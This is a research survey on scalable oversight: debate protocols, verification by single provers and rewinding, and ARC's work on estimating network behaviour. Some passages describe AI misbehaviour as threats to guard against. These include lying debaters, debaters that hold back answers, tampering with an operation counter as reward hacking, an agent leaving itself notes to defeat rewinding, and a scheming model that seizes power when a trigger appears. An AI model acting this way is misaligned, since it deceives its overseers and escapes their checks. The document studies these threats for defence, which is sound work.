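### Did this solve obfuscated arguments?

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes wrote that she was "really impressed by the technical work" but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title, which promised to avoid obfuscation, a bit misleading. Her original problem had been to distinguish a sound but fragile argument from an obfuscated one. A judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then ignore many sound ones too.

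Irving agreed and said experiments were needed. His team hoped for more debates between people and for datasets designed to expose obfuscated arguments. He thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. The post already included the caveat that the paper "does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice". Jacob Pfau, then at AISI, conceded less and thought the result should be significant news to most people who had followed the problem, unless they already knew that obfuscation need threaten only completeness.

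Barnes is right about the problem she posed. A mathematical proof in which every step matters is still unstable, so an honest prover may get no reward for it. The paper suggests handling such claims separately, such as by requiring proofs that a computer can check. But in earlier recursive debates a liar could win with an obfuscated argument, and the new protocol removes the incentive to use one. That is an improvement for training, because a system that goes unrewarded for some true answers is safer than one that learns to lie.

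### The questions AISI drew from the limits

AISI turned these weaknesses into questions for theorists. It asked them to remove a factor from the estimator's complexity or prove that the factor is necessary. This request contains several problems, because the factors have different sources. The factor exponential in q appears because the estimator keeps a separate probability for each of the 2^q possible combinations of answers. The d² appears because the combined error from all the rounds must stay within the total allowed error η. An existing algorithm has a better dependence on 2^q, but it adds a factor about as large as the number of weights in the debaters' neural networks.

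In the 2018 protocol, Bob could answer Alice's point about the passport with a point of his own, but an estimator can only give probabilities. AISI also asks for a protocol that restores counterarguments, and ideally cross-examination, without allowing obfuscated arguments again. It suggests borrowing from interactive proofs with several provers. Another question is whether the prover can succeed with less accurate estimates of where to bet.

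The definition of stability awkwardly makes each probability depend on the answers before it, largely because this suits the proof. AISI asks for a better definition, and a revised version of the paper now gives one. Only the overall probability of each subclaim has to be within ε of the truth, and the conclusion may be off by up to ρε, where ρ can now exceed 1. If all 99 subclaims are true, ρ is 99 when the conclusion needs every one and just under 2 when it needs a majority. Complexity theorists already study ρ as *fractional block sensitivity*. ρ also indicates how many debates training needs before the estimator's objections start to matter. Over three rounds, the number is on the order of 2³ = 8 for the majority, compared with 99³, or almost a million, if an opponent picks subclaims at random. The estimator's size is still exponential in q.

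Definitions of this kind don't help if a single fragile step comes at the start. For example, an AI system might restate a vague question precisely before collecting evidence, and a bad restatement would ruin everything after it. The 2025 theorems assume that everyone knows which steps are fragile, an assumption AISI considers unrealistic. AISI suspects that deliberate mistakes do more damage than accidental ones, and asks whether ruling out only deliberate mistakes would require less stability. Its list also covers debaters that hold back their best answers and judges who make systematic errors.

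The best-defined question is whether finding the estimator has to take exponential time. The existence proof starts with an estimator that gives every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever the prover could tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them towards the truth. The number of adjustments is limited, so the finished estimator is not too large. But each adjustment uses the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. AISI conjectures that exponential time is unavoidable, but it also asks for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time method would work. Such a method would give developers a way to build the estimator. A proof that none exists would leave them relying on ordinary training, which may still find the estimator. Irving and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that Go programs had reached superhuman strength by playing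 against themselves, although the researchers knew of no theory that explained why such training should converge.

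## What theorists proved about debate and its alternatives

In 2018 Irving and colleagues worked out which problems a debate can settle, but not how much of the debate the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues answered the second question in February 2026, assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. Later papers that year covered what a judge can do when the opponent cannot find the error in an argument, or when there is no opponent.

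### How much the judge has to read

Suppose Alice argues that f(x) = 0 and Bob argues that f(x) = 1, where f is a known function and x is an n-bit input. They take turns writing bits. The judge can read any bit of x or of the debate, choosing each one based on the bits already read. The *debate query complexity* of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest ℓ for which some set of rules lets the honest debater always win when the judge reads at most ℓ bits. The debate itself can be any length.

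If a circuit with s gates computes f, and each gate has at most two inputs, then

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(s) + 3.

The proof has Alice write down the value of every gate. Bob then writes the number of one gate, either because its value does not follow from its inputs or because it is the output gate and Alice has given it the value 1. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then the values of that gate and its two inputs. With 2²⁰ gates, that comes to 23 bits. If f(x) is 0, Alice can write the true values, and neither objection applies to any gate. If f(x) is 1, correct gates produce a 1, so Alice can write 0 for the output only if at least one gate is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination, although, unlike in the 2020 version, nobody questions a saved copy of a debater.

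The judge cannot read many fewer bits than this. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible runs. If f depends on every bit of x, those positions must include all n bits, so ℓ is at least log₂(n). Letting the judge flip coins saves at most three bits.

The main theorem is about a class called PSPACE/poly. It is PSPACE with one addition: the computer also gets a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the input. The theorem is that

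PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) = O(log n)}.

One direction of the proof starts from an ordinary debate, in which the judge runs a polynomial-time program on the whole transcript. Alice also writes out every step of that program, Bob points to a step, and the judge checks it. In the other direction, a judge who reads a·log₂(n) bits can reach at most nᵃ places, so a table of polynomial size can describe everything the judge might do and serve as the hint.

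Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input requires only about 20 queries, however hard the problem is. This is too optimistic, because O(log n) omits a constant. If the judge's program has n³ gates, the proof requires the judge to read 63 bits, which is still very little of the input.

Complexity theorists may care more about what this bound implies for circuit size. If someone finds a problem in P for which the judge must read at least log₂(n) + 6 bits, then log₂(n) + 6 ≤ log₂(s) + 3, so any circuit for that problem has s ≥ 8n gates. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote, the best lower bound for an explicit problem of this kind was about 5n. Proving that a judge needs a few extra bits would therefore be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, and someone could work on it without any interest in AI.

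The paper contributes less to AISI's request to restore cross-examination to prover-estimator debate without obfuscated arguments. The obfuscation problem does not arise in the paper's setting because Bob can find any error. For the circuit bound, he only has to evaluate the circuit himself, but for the PSPACE/poly theorem he needs unlimited computing power.

### When Bob cannot find the error

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a protocol that addresses the same problems as prover-estimator debate without using an estimator. Alice splits a claim into sub-claims, and Bob chooses which one to examine. He relies on a measure of how easily a few errors could overturn Alice's conclusion, and does not have to know which sub-claims are false.

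Suppose there are q sub-claims, Alice says whether each is true, and an agreed rule turns her answers into a verdict. A *sensitive block* is a set B of sub-claims such that reversing her answers on exactly those sub-claims would change the verdict. The *fractional block sensitivity* is the largest total weight that one can spread over the sensitive blocks without any sub-claim bearing more than 1:

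maximise Σ w_B, where w_B ≥ 0 and, for every sub-claim i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

This is a linear program, and every linear program has a *dual* with the same optimum. In this case the dual puts weights on the sub-claims instead:

minimise Σ tᵢ, where tᵢ ≥ 0 and, for every sensitive block B, the weights of the sub-claims in B add up to at least 1.

In the example of the 99 papers, the claim is true if a majority support it. If Alice says 66 do, at least 17 of those answers must be wrong for the true number to be 49 or fewer, so giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 satisfies the dual. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9. No smaller total is possible, because spreading the block weights equally over all groups of 17 from the 66 also gives 66/17. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, the sensitivity is 50.

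Sub-claims can have different weights. Suppose the conclusion also requires that the papers all measure the same thing. A lie about that sub-claim alone would change the verdict, so its weight must be 1, and the total rises to 1 + 66/17, or about 4.9. Bob should then spend about a fifth of his checks on it.

The protocol has a limit ρ on the sensitivity and works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into q sub-claims and says whether each is true. These answers have to imply her answer to the question.
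2. Bob solves the dual program. If the minimum is more than ρ, Alice's argument is too sensitive and she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, choosing sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/Σt.
4. They repeat these steps on the chosen sub-claim. After d rounds, a human checks the sub-claim that remains.

Suppose Alice's answer is false but her argument passes step 2. Let B be the set of sub-claims she got wrong. Correcting exactly those sub-claims would change her verdict to the true one, so B is a sensitive block. The weights in B therefore add up to at least 1, while all the weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a sub-claim in B with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice must then defend another false answer. After d rounds, the human catches her with probability at least ρ^(−d).

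An honest Alice whose arguments stay within the limit never loses, so a single loss shows that she lied or exceeded the limit. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, and 293 debates will expose it with 99% probability. Each debate requires one human check, so this takes 293 checks, compared with 99³ = 970,299 for going through the whole tree.

This relies heavily on Alice never losing when she is honest. If an honest Alice mispredicted the human's verdict 1% of the time, she would lose about three of the 293 debates. A liar whom Bob catches at the minimum rate would lose four or five, so the judge would need many more debates to tell the two apart reliably.

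Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. Suppose every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the questions at the bottom are all different. Then being right with probability 1 − ε requires at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d checks. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and a 1% error rate, that is 63 checks. The proof uses the weights on the blocks to decide how to hide lies. In the example of the 66 papers, a liar would choose 17 at random to lie about. Over the whole tree, this method changes the verdict while making each answer at the bottom false with probability at most ρ^(−d). A person who makes m checks therefore finds a false answer with probability at most m/ρ^d, and otherwise sees nothing unusual.

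The lower bound is consistent with the 23-bit result because it counts Bob's checks as well as the human's. If Bob could examine all 970,299 end points himself, he could take the human straight to an error. The bound is also specific to a given tree, so a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion might need fewer checks.

AISI had asked whether its definition of stability was the right one. This result is close to a complete answer for arguments that a judge checks by splitting them up, because ρ determines both the resources the protocol needs and, up to a logarithmic factor, the least that any protocol could need. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

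AISI's questions about the size of the estimator are still open, but they matter less now that there is a protocol that doesn't use one. Bob may face part of the same difficulty, because his linear program has a constraint for every sensitive block, and the blocks are drawn from the 2⁹⁹ subsets of 99 sub-claims. Symmetry makes the solution obvious for a majority rule, but perhaps not for an irregular one.

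AISI also asked whether the prover could succeed with less accurate probabilities. Alice needs no probabilities in the new protocol, but she still has to know which sub-claims are true. The protocol does little to bring back counterarguments, since Bob can only call an argument too sensitive or pick a sub-claim.

Guan and Hou at Harvard trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on prover-estimator debate. The sub-claims drifted from the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve. The models may have been too weak to carry out the debate, and Guan and Hou do not regard the result as refuting the theory.

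### One prover and no opponent

Debate usually requires at least one honest side. The theorems show that debate rewards honesty, but not that training will produce an honest debater, and two copies of the same model might share a dishonest aim. *How to Avoid Debate*, published by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi in July 2026, is about what a verifier can learn from a single untrusted prover. Their objection to debate applies less to Li and colleagues' later protocol. In that protocol, Bob needs no knowledge of the subject, so the judge could replace him with an ordinary program that solves the dual and picks a sub-claim.

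No method with a single prover can work for every computation. Suppose a prover reports whether the number of yes answers to a million human judgments is odd or even. One false answer changes the result, and a verifier who makes only a few spot checks will almost certainly miss it. In a debate, an opponent who knew the answers could point out the false one, which a lone prover has no reason to do.

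In 2025 Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no efficient interactive proof can cover all computations that consult an oracle. The barrier remains even if the verifier only needs protection against provers with limited computing power. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) traces barriers of this kind to 1988 work by Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser.

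Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore restrict the computation or the oracle. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The odd-or-even computation is not robust at all, but a clear majority is. Their simplest protocol for robust computations has three steps:

1. The prover runs the computation, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, known as a hash tree.
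2. The prover uses a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992 to show that it knows a list with this fingerprint, and that the computation gives the claimed result when it uses the answers on that list.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong. The chance that every check misses them is less than (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below e⁻², or about 14%. With ε = 5%, that takes 40 checks, regardless of the list's length. Running the protocol three times brings the chance below 0.3%. The fingerprint stops the prover from changing its answers once it knows which ones the verifier will check.

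Another protocol needs only one check, provided that a low-degree polynomial gives the oracle's answers. Questions and answers are then elements of a large finite field, a number system in which one can add, multiply and divide. The prover commits to a polynomial G that passes through all the questions and a polynomial F that passes through all the answers. For an oracle O, an honest prover's polynomials satisfy F(u) = O(G(u)) at every point u, including points that correspond to no question in the computation.

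If an answer is wrong, the two sides of the equation are different polynomials, which can agree at only a limited number of points. The verifier picks u at random and tests the equation there. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 1,000, the two sides agree at no more than about a billion points. In a field of 2⁶⁴ elements, the verifier therefore misses the wrong answer with probability below one in ten billion.

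This could work for a database, which can be extended to a polynomial in a standard way. It is hard to see how it could work for human judgment, because G(u) will usually be an arbitrary field element, and nobody could say what a person's verdict on it would be.

Both protocols also require a full description of the computation in advance. To check whether a research paper is sound, the verifier would need a written procedure covering every question to ask and how to combine the answers. Li and colleagues require only an agreed rule for combining sub-claims, and Alice can choose the sub-claims as she goes. Chen, Kalai and Xi say that handling tasks nobody knows how to describe is an open problem.

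Their definition of robustness also works poorly for uneven arguments. In the example with the extra sub-claim about measurement, one wrong answer in 100 can change the verdict, so ε has to be below 1%. The protocol would then need more than 200 checks of 100 sub-claims, whereas Bob, who weights the sub-claims unequally, has a one in five chance of catching the lie with a single check.

### Rewinding the prover

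A verifier that runs an AI model on its own computers can save the model's state and restore it later. Guan and colleagues use this to replace the hash tree. The prover computes a complete record of the computation, including the oracle's claimed answers, and encodes it so that the verifier can test it by reading a few symbols. The verifier then saves the prover's state and restores it before asking for each symbol. The prover therefore has no memory of the other requests and cannot adapt its reply to them.

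Barnes and Christiano had the same idea when they let a debater question a saved copy of its opponent. Here the verifier does the questioning, and there is no opponent.

Rewinding reduces the computation the protocol needs. After a one-time preparation for each circuit, the verifier's work depends on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε, and hardly at all on the size of the circuit. The prover's work grows only in proportion to the computation, whereas Chen, Kalai and Xi guarantee only that it is polynomial.

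| Protocol | Which cheating provers it withstands | Checks against the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How to Avoid Debate*, robust computation, checksums | Any | About k/ε, if the questions come in k successive levels | Grows with k and the depth of the circuit |
| *How to Avoid Debate*, robust computation, hash tree | Those with limited computing power | About 2/ε | A fixed number |
| *How to Avoid Debate*, low-degree oracle | Those with limited computing power | 1 | Grows with the logarithm of the input length |
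| Guan and colleagues, robust computation, rewinding | Any that the verifier can fully rewind | About 2/ε | Grows with the logarithm of the circuit size |

The rewinding protocol also uses no cryptography. Hash trees depend on unproven assumptions, and Guan and colleagues doubt it is prudent to base oversight on such assumptions as AI brings them under increasing scrutiny.

The guarantee fails if the prover can store anything outside the state that the verifier restores. An AI agent with access to a file system or the web could leave itself a note about earlier questions. Buhl and colleagues' safety case describes a sealed data centre that the company resets after each task, which would be more suitable than an ordinary office computer.

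Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on handwritten digits, with a task based on the 2018 debate experiment. The oracle was a classifier that used six pixels of an image and was right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran it on many random sets of six pixels and took a majority vote. With about 67 million (2²⁶) sets, the verifier made around 80 checks and took 12% as long as direct evaluation. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. The probability of accepting a false result was below 1 in a trillion.

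These figures show that the protocol runs, but not that this task requires it. As Guan and colleagues point out, a verifier could estimate the majority without a prover by sampling about 80 sets. They also chose images on which the vote was fairly robust. A prover becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, but their test included no such questions.

Their other experiment used no oracle. They took Flock, an existing system for proving that a computer has calculated a batch of hash values correctly, and replaced its cryptographic commitments with rewinding. The prover ran about twice as fast, partly because the security requirement was lower. An attacker can keep trying to break Flock in private until an attempt works, whereas a prover under the verifier's control gets one attempt, which the verifier sees.

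AISI had suggested improving debate by borrowing from proofs with several provers. Guan and colleagues use a similar idea, showing that one prover that the verifier can rewind is as powerful as several provers that cannot communicate. But they use it to avoid debate, and they do not answer AISI's request for a debate with counterarguments.

### Who did the work

None of the four papers cites the Alignment Project's list of questions, so a match with a listed question does not show that the list prompted the work. Six people wrote *Debate is efficient with your time*. Irving and Simon Marshall were at AISI, and two others were at Google DeepMind. Marshall had done a doctorate in quantum computing and some AI safety projects alongside it. The other two, Ilan Newman of the University of Haifa and Mario Szegedy of Rutgers, are complexity theorists from outside the AI institutes and companies.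 Szegedy helped prove the PCP theorem, and the paper removes the judge's coin flips using a theorem Newman published in 1991. The paper has no acknowledgements that might explain how Newman and Szegedy became involved.

The paper by Li and colleagues has four authors, two at the University of Texas, one at Berkeley, and Brown-Cohen at Google DeepMind. Aaronson's grant from Coefficient Giving supported Li, and the paper lists no AISI funding. The paper's dual program is essentially a measure that Aaronson defined in a 2008 paper on quantum computing, long before he worked on alignment.

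AISI's Alignment Project helped fund both papers on single provers, according to their acknowledgments, so its money reached cryptographers even though none of the eight awards described earlier went to one. Kalai had already designed, with Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum, a proof system for checking work that a weak computer delegates to a strong one, and the checksum protocol uses it. She and Xi worked on the rewinding paper with Ziyi Guan, who had helped prove the 2025 impossibility theorem, and Ron Rothblum, whose earlier work with Guy Rothblum is also part of the checksum protocol.

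This line of research probably began before the grant. *How to Avoid Debate* quotes AISI's alignment team on why a proof has to work with any oracle to be relevant to AI safety. Its reference list gives an access date of 26 June 2025 for that argument, almost five weeks before the Alignment Project opened.

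## Estimating what a neural network does without sampling it

A proof of ARC's no-coincidence conjecture would not provide a way to explain a real network. In 2025 ARC switched to a question on which it can measure progress. It asks whether an algorithm, given a network's weights, can estimate the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computing.

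Random sampling is hard to beat because it works on any network, even one that nobody understands. But it is poor at estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose a developer has a *catastrophe detector*, a program that labels each output of a model as catastrophic or not, and can run only 10,000 tests. If the detector flags none of the outputs, the true rate of catastrophes could still be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. Over a billion uses, the first rate means about 10,000 catastrophes and the second probably means none. ARC calls the task of distinguishing such rates *low-probability estimation*.

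In ARC's example, the detector fires only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so a sampler would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see a single case. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability from a few million runs and multiply the results. But if the conditions always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The evidence for independence has to come from the structure of the network.

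ARC's early attempt to estimate rare behaviour in small language models without sampling did worse than importance sampling, which tries the inputs most likely to cause that behaviour. In a talk on *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC argued that methods that ignore a model's internals would fail in some plausible cases. He added that developers would still have to define what counts as a catastrophe, even with a perfect estimator.

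### The matching sampling principle

ARC published its new target, the matching sampling principle, in November 2025. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ on an input x in a context c. The principle is that every architecture M has an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, that gives G three properties for every ε > 0:

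- G takes at most a constant factor longer than running the network 1/ε² times.
- Its error is no worse than that of sampling, on average over random contexts:

  E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

- G is "mechanistic".

For ε = 0.01, G can use about as much computing as 10,000 runs of the network and has to be as accurate as the average of those runs. The context prevents a trivial solution in which π contains the network's average output and G copies it, because π is too short to list the answers for every context.

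The principle requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", because otherwise sampling itself would satisfy it, but ARC has no formal definition of the term. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer gives the working rule that an estimator must never assume that behaviour it has not seen resembles behaviour it has seen. In his example, each number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose the scores of 1,000 random numbers add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator might start by treating the scores as independent coin flips. The unchecked scores then count as zero on average, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, which is almost exactly zero. This is much closer to the truth, because the scores nearly cancel out. The Riemann hypothesis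 implies that they cancel almost as well as coin flips would.

The principle as a whole would make a poor entry on a list for theorists because one of its terms is undefined. Special cases that fix an architecture and a distribution of weights are much better, since a theorist can then look for an algorithm that performs as well as sampling without drawing any samples.

ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will be far better on highly structured networks, as in the example of the three conditions. But an explanation is useful only if someone can find it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does, and the structure in a network's finished weights could be hidden in the same way. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, in which an "explaining" algorithm follows the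 network's training and builds π as the structure forms. The explaining algorithm can take at most a constant factor longer than the training. If the two took equally long, a model with an explanation would cost a developer twice as much as one without.

### Wide random networks

Networks with random weights need no explanation, so ARC started with those. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a paper partly funded by AISI's Alignment Project, is about the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple kind of network in which every neuron in a layer feeds into every neuron in the next:

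M_θ(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ(W⁽ᴸ⁾ … φ(W⁽¹⁾x) …).

The network has L hidden layers of n neurons each. Each W is an n × n matrix of independent, normally distributed weights with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the activation function φ acts on each neuron separately. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and must estimate the average of each output over these inputs.

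For a neuron in the first layer, this is a short calculation. Suppose the neuron has two inputs with weights 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted sum of the inputs is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would take around 21,000 inputs to estimate this average to within about 1%.

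Deeper layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer normally distributed. ARC describes them by their *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from normal. The algorithm chooses a maximum order K and works through the network:

1. Every input starts with a variance of 1, and all other cumulants are zero.
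2. At each weight matrix, the new neurons are weighted sums of the old ones, so their cumulants follow exactly.
3. At each activation function, the algorithm replaces φ with a short series of polynomials and uses it to estimate the new cumulants.
4. At the output, the first-order cumulants are the answer.

The errors come from cutting off the series in step 3. For two different neurons, the omitted terms are small because the neurons' covariance is typically around 1/√n, or about 0.06 for n = 256. But a neuron's variance does not shrink as n grows, so ARC had to separately calculate the terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. Without this change and another small correction, making the network wider did not reduce the error.

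The main theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a polynomial activation function and a target error ε that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. Sampling achieves a mean squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²), since each run of the network takes about n² steps. ARC's basic algorithm matches this. A version that stores the cumulants more compactly takes O(n/ε²), which is n times faster, if ε² = O(1/n²). For n = 256, this roughly means that the target accuracy must be at least that of 65,000 samples. The guarantee holds on average over random weights, so the algorithm could still do badly on a particular network.

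The experiments mostly used ReLU, which the proof does not cover because it is not a polynomial, though ARC expects to be able to extend the proof. At width 256 and with equal compute, ARC's best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight layers, they began to lose to sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons measure compute by counting arithmetic operations, but minor operations that barely affect the count take up most of the running time in ARC's current code.

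ARC also tested its algorithm on rare events by estimating how often a neuron's input exceeds 3 in networks with four hidden layers. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, its typical error was under 30%, whereas that many samples would usually include no cases. It beat the other methods ARC tried down to probabilities of about 1 in 57 million. These results are much better evidence for low-probability estimation than the early language-model results, but they cover only untrained networks.

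ARC also used the algorithm's estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because a partly trained network no longer has random weights. ARC has also matched sampling on other random problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. In November 2025 it reported partial progress on two-layer networks whose second layer is trained. In these networks, the higher cumulants may be larger than the lower ones, so the estimator can't safely ignore them and needs an explanation.

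### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC's method breaks down as networks get deeper, so ARC launched a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to find better ones. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), ARC said it was "very confident" that others could significantly improve its methods. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each neuron in the last layer. They can use any method, including sampling.

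AIcrowd compares the estimates with averages over a very large number of samples. A program's score on each network is

mean squared error × max(0.5, share of the computing budget used),

and the lowest average score wins. A program that exceeds its budget on a network gets the score for guessing zero everywhere.

The warm-up round in May 2026 used networks with 8 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), Phase 1 used 32 layers of the same width and offered $50,000 in prizes. Its compute budget was enough to run a network on about 65,000 inputs. Phase 2 offered another $100,000 and closed on 17 October, as AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) had announced. It used 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, which probably suits ARC's approach better. ARC conjectures that the approach's error grows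 with a power of L/n, the ratio of depth to width, which fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2.

A search in early December 2026 found no official results for either phase, but some contestants have described their entries. In Phase 1, skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reported a score 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling on the 50 public networks. The program runs every network on the same carefully spaced inputs and uses a fast method of multiplying matrices. Roughly 2.7 of the 4.2 came from greater accuracy and the rest from using less than the full budget. The Phase 2 entry *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) combines two estimates, giving 75% of the weight to one that carries covariances through the network and 25% to one from an improved form of sampling. ARC had strongly expected the best algorithms to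 avoid sampling entirely. These two entries show that sampling is still useful in deep networks, but they do not refute ARC's expectation, since neither is known to have won.

The published entries are also a poor guide to the leaders' methods. According to *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), by the contestant jamesrahenry, one entrant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 with better scores than their own. Almost none came with an explanation. People competing for the score prizes have good reason to keep their methods secret. ARC anticipated part of this problem and set aside $30,000 of the prize money for the best ideas. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code written by language models. It allows all of these in the main contest and encourages contestants to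 use AI. It also warned of possible tampering with the program that counts operations, which would be a form of reward hacking.

A contest has advantages over a conjecture. Small improvements count, a program can score the entries, and people can take part without knowing anything about alignment. A contest can also produce evidence against ARC's approach, if sampling keeps winning. But this contest covers only the part of the problem that can be solved without an explanation π. The networks are random, the inputs follow a known formula, and the quantity to estimate is an ordinary average, so a contestant could win without helping anyone explain a trained network.

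### David Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in its plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he put the chance of the full plan working at about 0%. He said his colleagues usually put it at 10–20%.

He worried most about facts that a model has simply learned from its data. No analysis of a model's weights can explain why "Obama" follows "Barack", so ARC has to accept some regularities without explanation. But if it accepts too many, it could also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" without explanation, and fail to notice deception.

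Matolcsi also doubted that ARC could direct its effort to the right facts. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but has no theory connecting them. An algorithm that looks for good explanations might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's law of gravity and never explain why the model behaves well. Agents outside the model create a similar difficulty. People can explain why a shop has food by saying its staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. The same kind of explanation for an AI system ("it wants the camera to show a diamond in the vault, and it is competent") would not reveal whether the system had protected the diamond or tampered with the camera.

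ARC's researchers conceded some of this in 2025. One first argued that a formal framework for explaining networks would be valuable even without the full plan, but agreed after further discussion that any realistic use in alignment would have to deal with facts learned from data.

A longer reply came in 2026 from someone who had just returned to ARC, probably Paul Christiano. ARC had previously been willing to treat "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact, but it now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. For example, ARC should be able to predict how much losing a queen hurts a chess program's chances more accurately than by playing out games. On this view, ARC no longer has to choose which facts deserve an explanation. A model with a trillion parameters gets a single explanation about as large as the model, and the estimator works out unimportant details when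 it needs them. ARC would prefer the simplest facts about the outside world that account for the model's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model.

This is a good answer to where to draw the line in a closed system such as chess. But it makes the plan more ambitious, and nobody has yet produced such an explanation for a trained network of any real complexity. For models trained on real data, ARC prefers simple facts but has no tested method for finding them. Matolcsi thanked ARC for the update but said he was too out of touch with the work to respond.

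He also raised an objection that the reply did not address. A scheming model might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, the large number from the discussion of obfuscated arguments, and then try to seize power. No one can currently write down an input containing those factors, and a random guess would almost never find them. Even a perfect estimate of the risk over ordinary inputs would therefore be too small to influence training. ARC hopes to describe distributions of inputs that nobody can sample from, such as inputs that contain the factors, but this is also untested.

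### ARC's plan in 2026

Winer, giving his own view, describes a plan with four essential parts. ARC would watch a model's training for new structure and turn that structure into advice for an estimator. It would also need a way to handle real-world inputs and a mathematical definition of good behaviour. Developers could then estimate the chance of a catastrophe and train the model to reduce it.

Winer sees much progress only on the estimators. On finding structure, he says ARC does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type". ARC suspects that the right advice is a compressed description of how the network was produced. For example, the rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Winer considers the definition of good behaviour the most neglected part.

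Real-world data now looks more manageable. The estimator can use samples to learn about the world, as long as it does not use them to judge the model. Suppose x is normally distributed with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, and the goal is to estimate the average of x². One method is to average the squares of the samples. Another is to estimate the mean from the samples, square it and add 1. If the true mean is 1, the second method has about a third less squared error. A language model's inputs have no such formula, and Winer says ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

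An optional fifth part, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, would flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason. Winer writes that it would cure deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, but he cannot say how the detection would work.

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation. But he thinks finding the explanation for what a network has learned is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

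## Backdoors as a question about learning and cryptography

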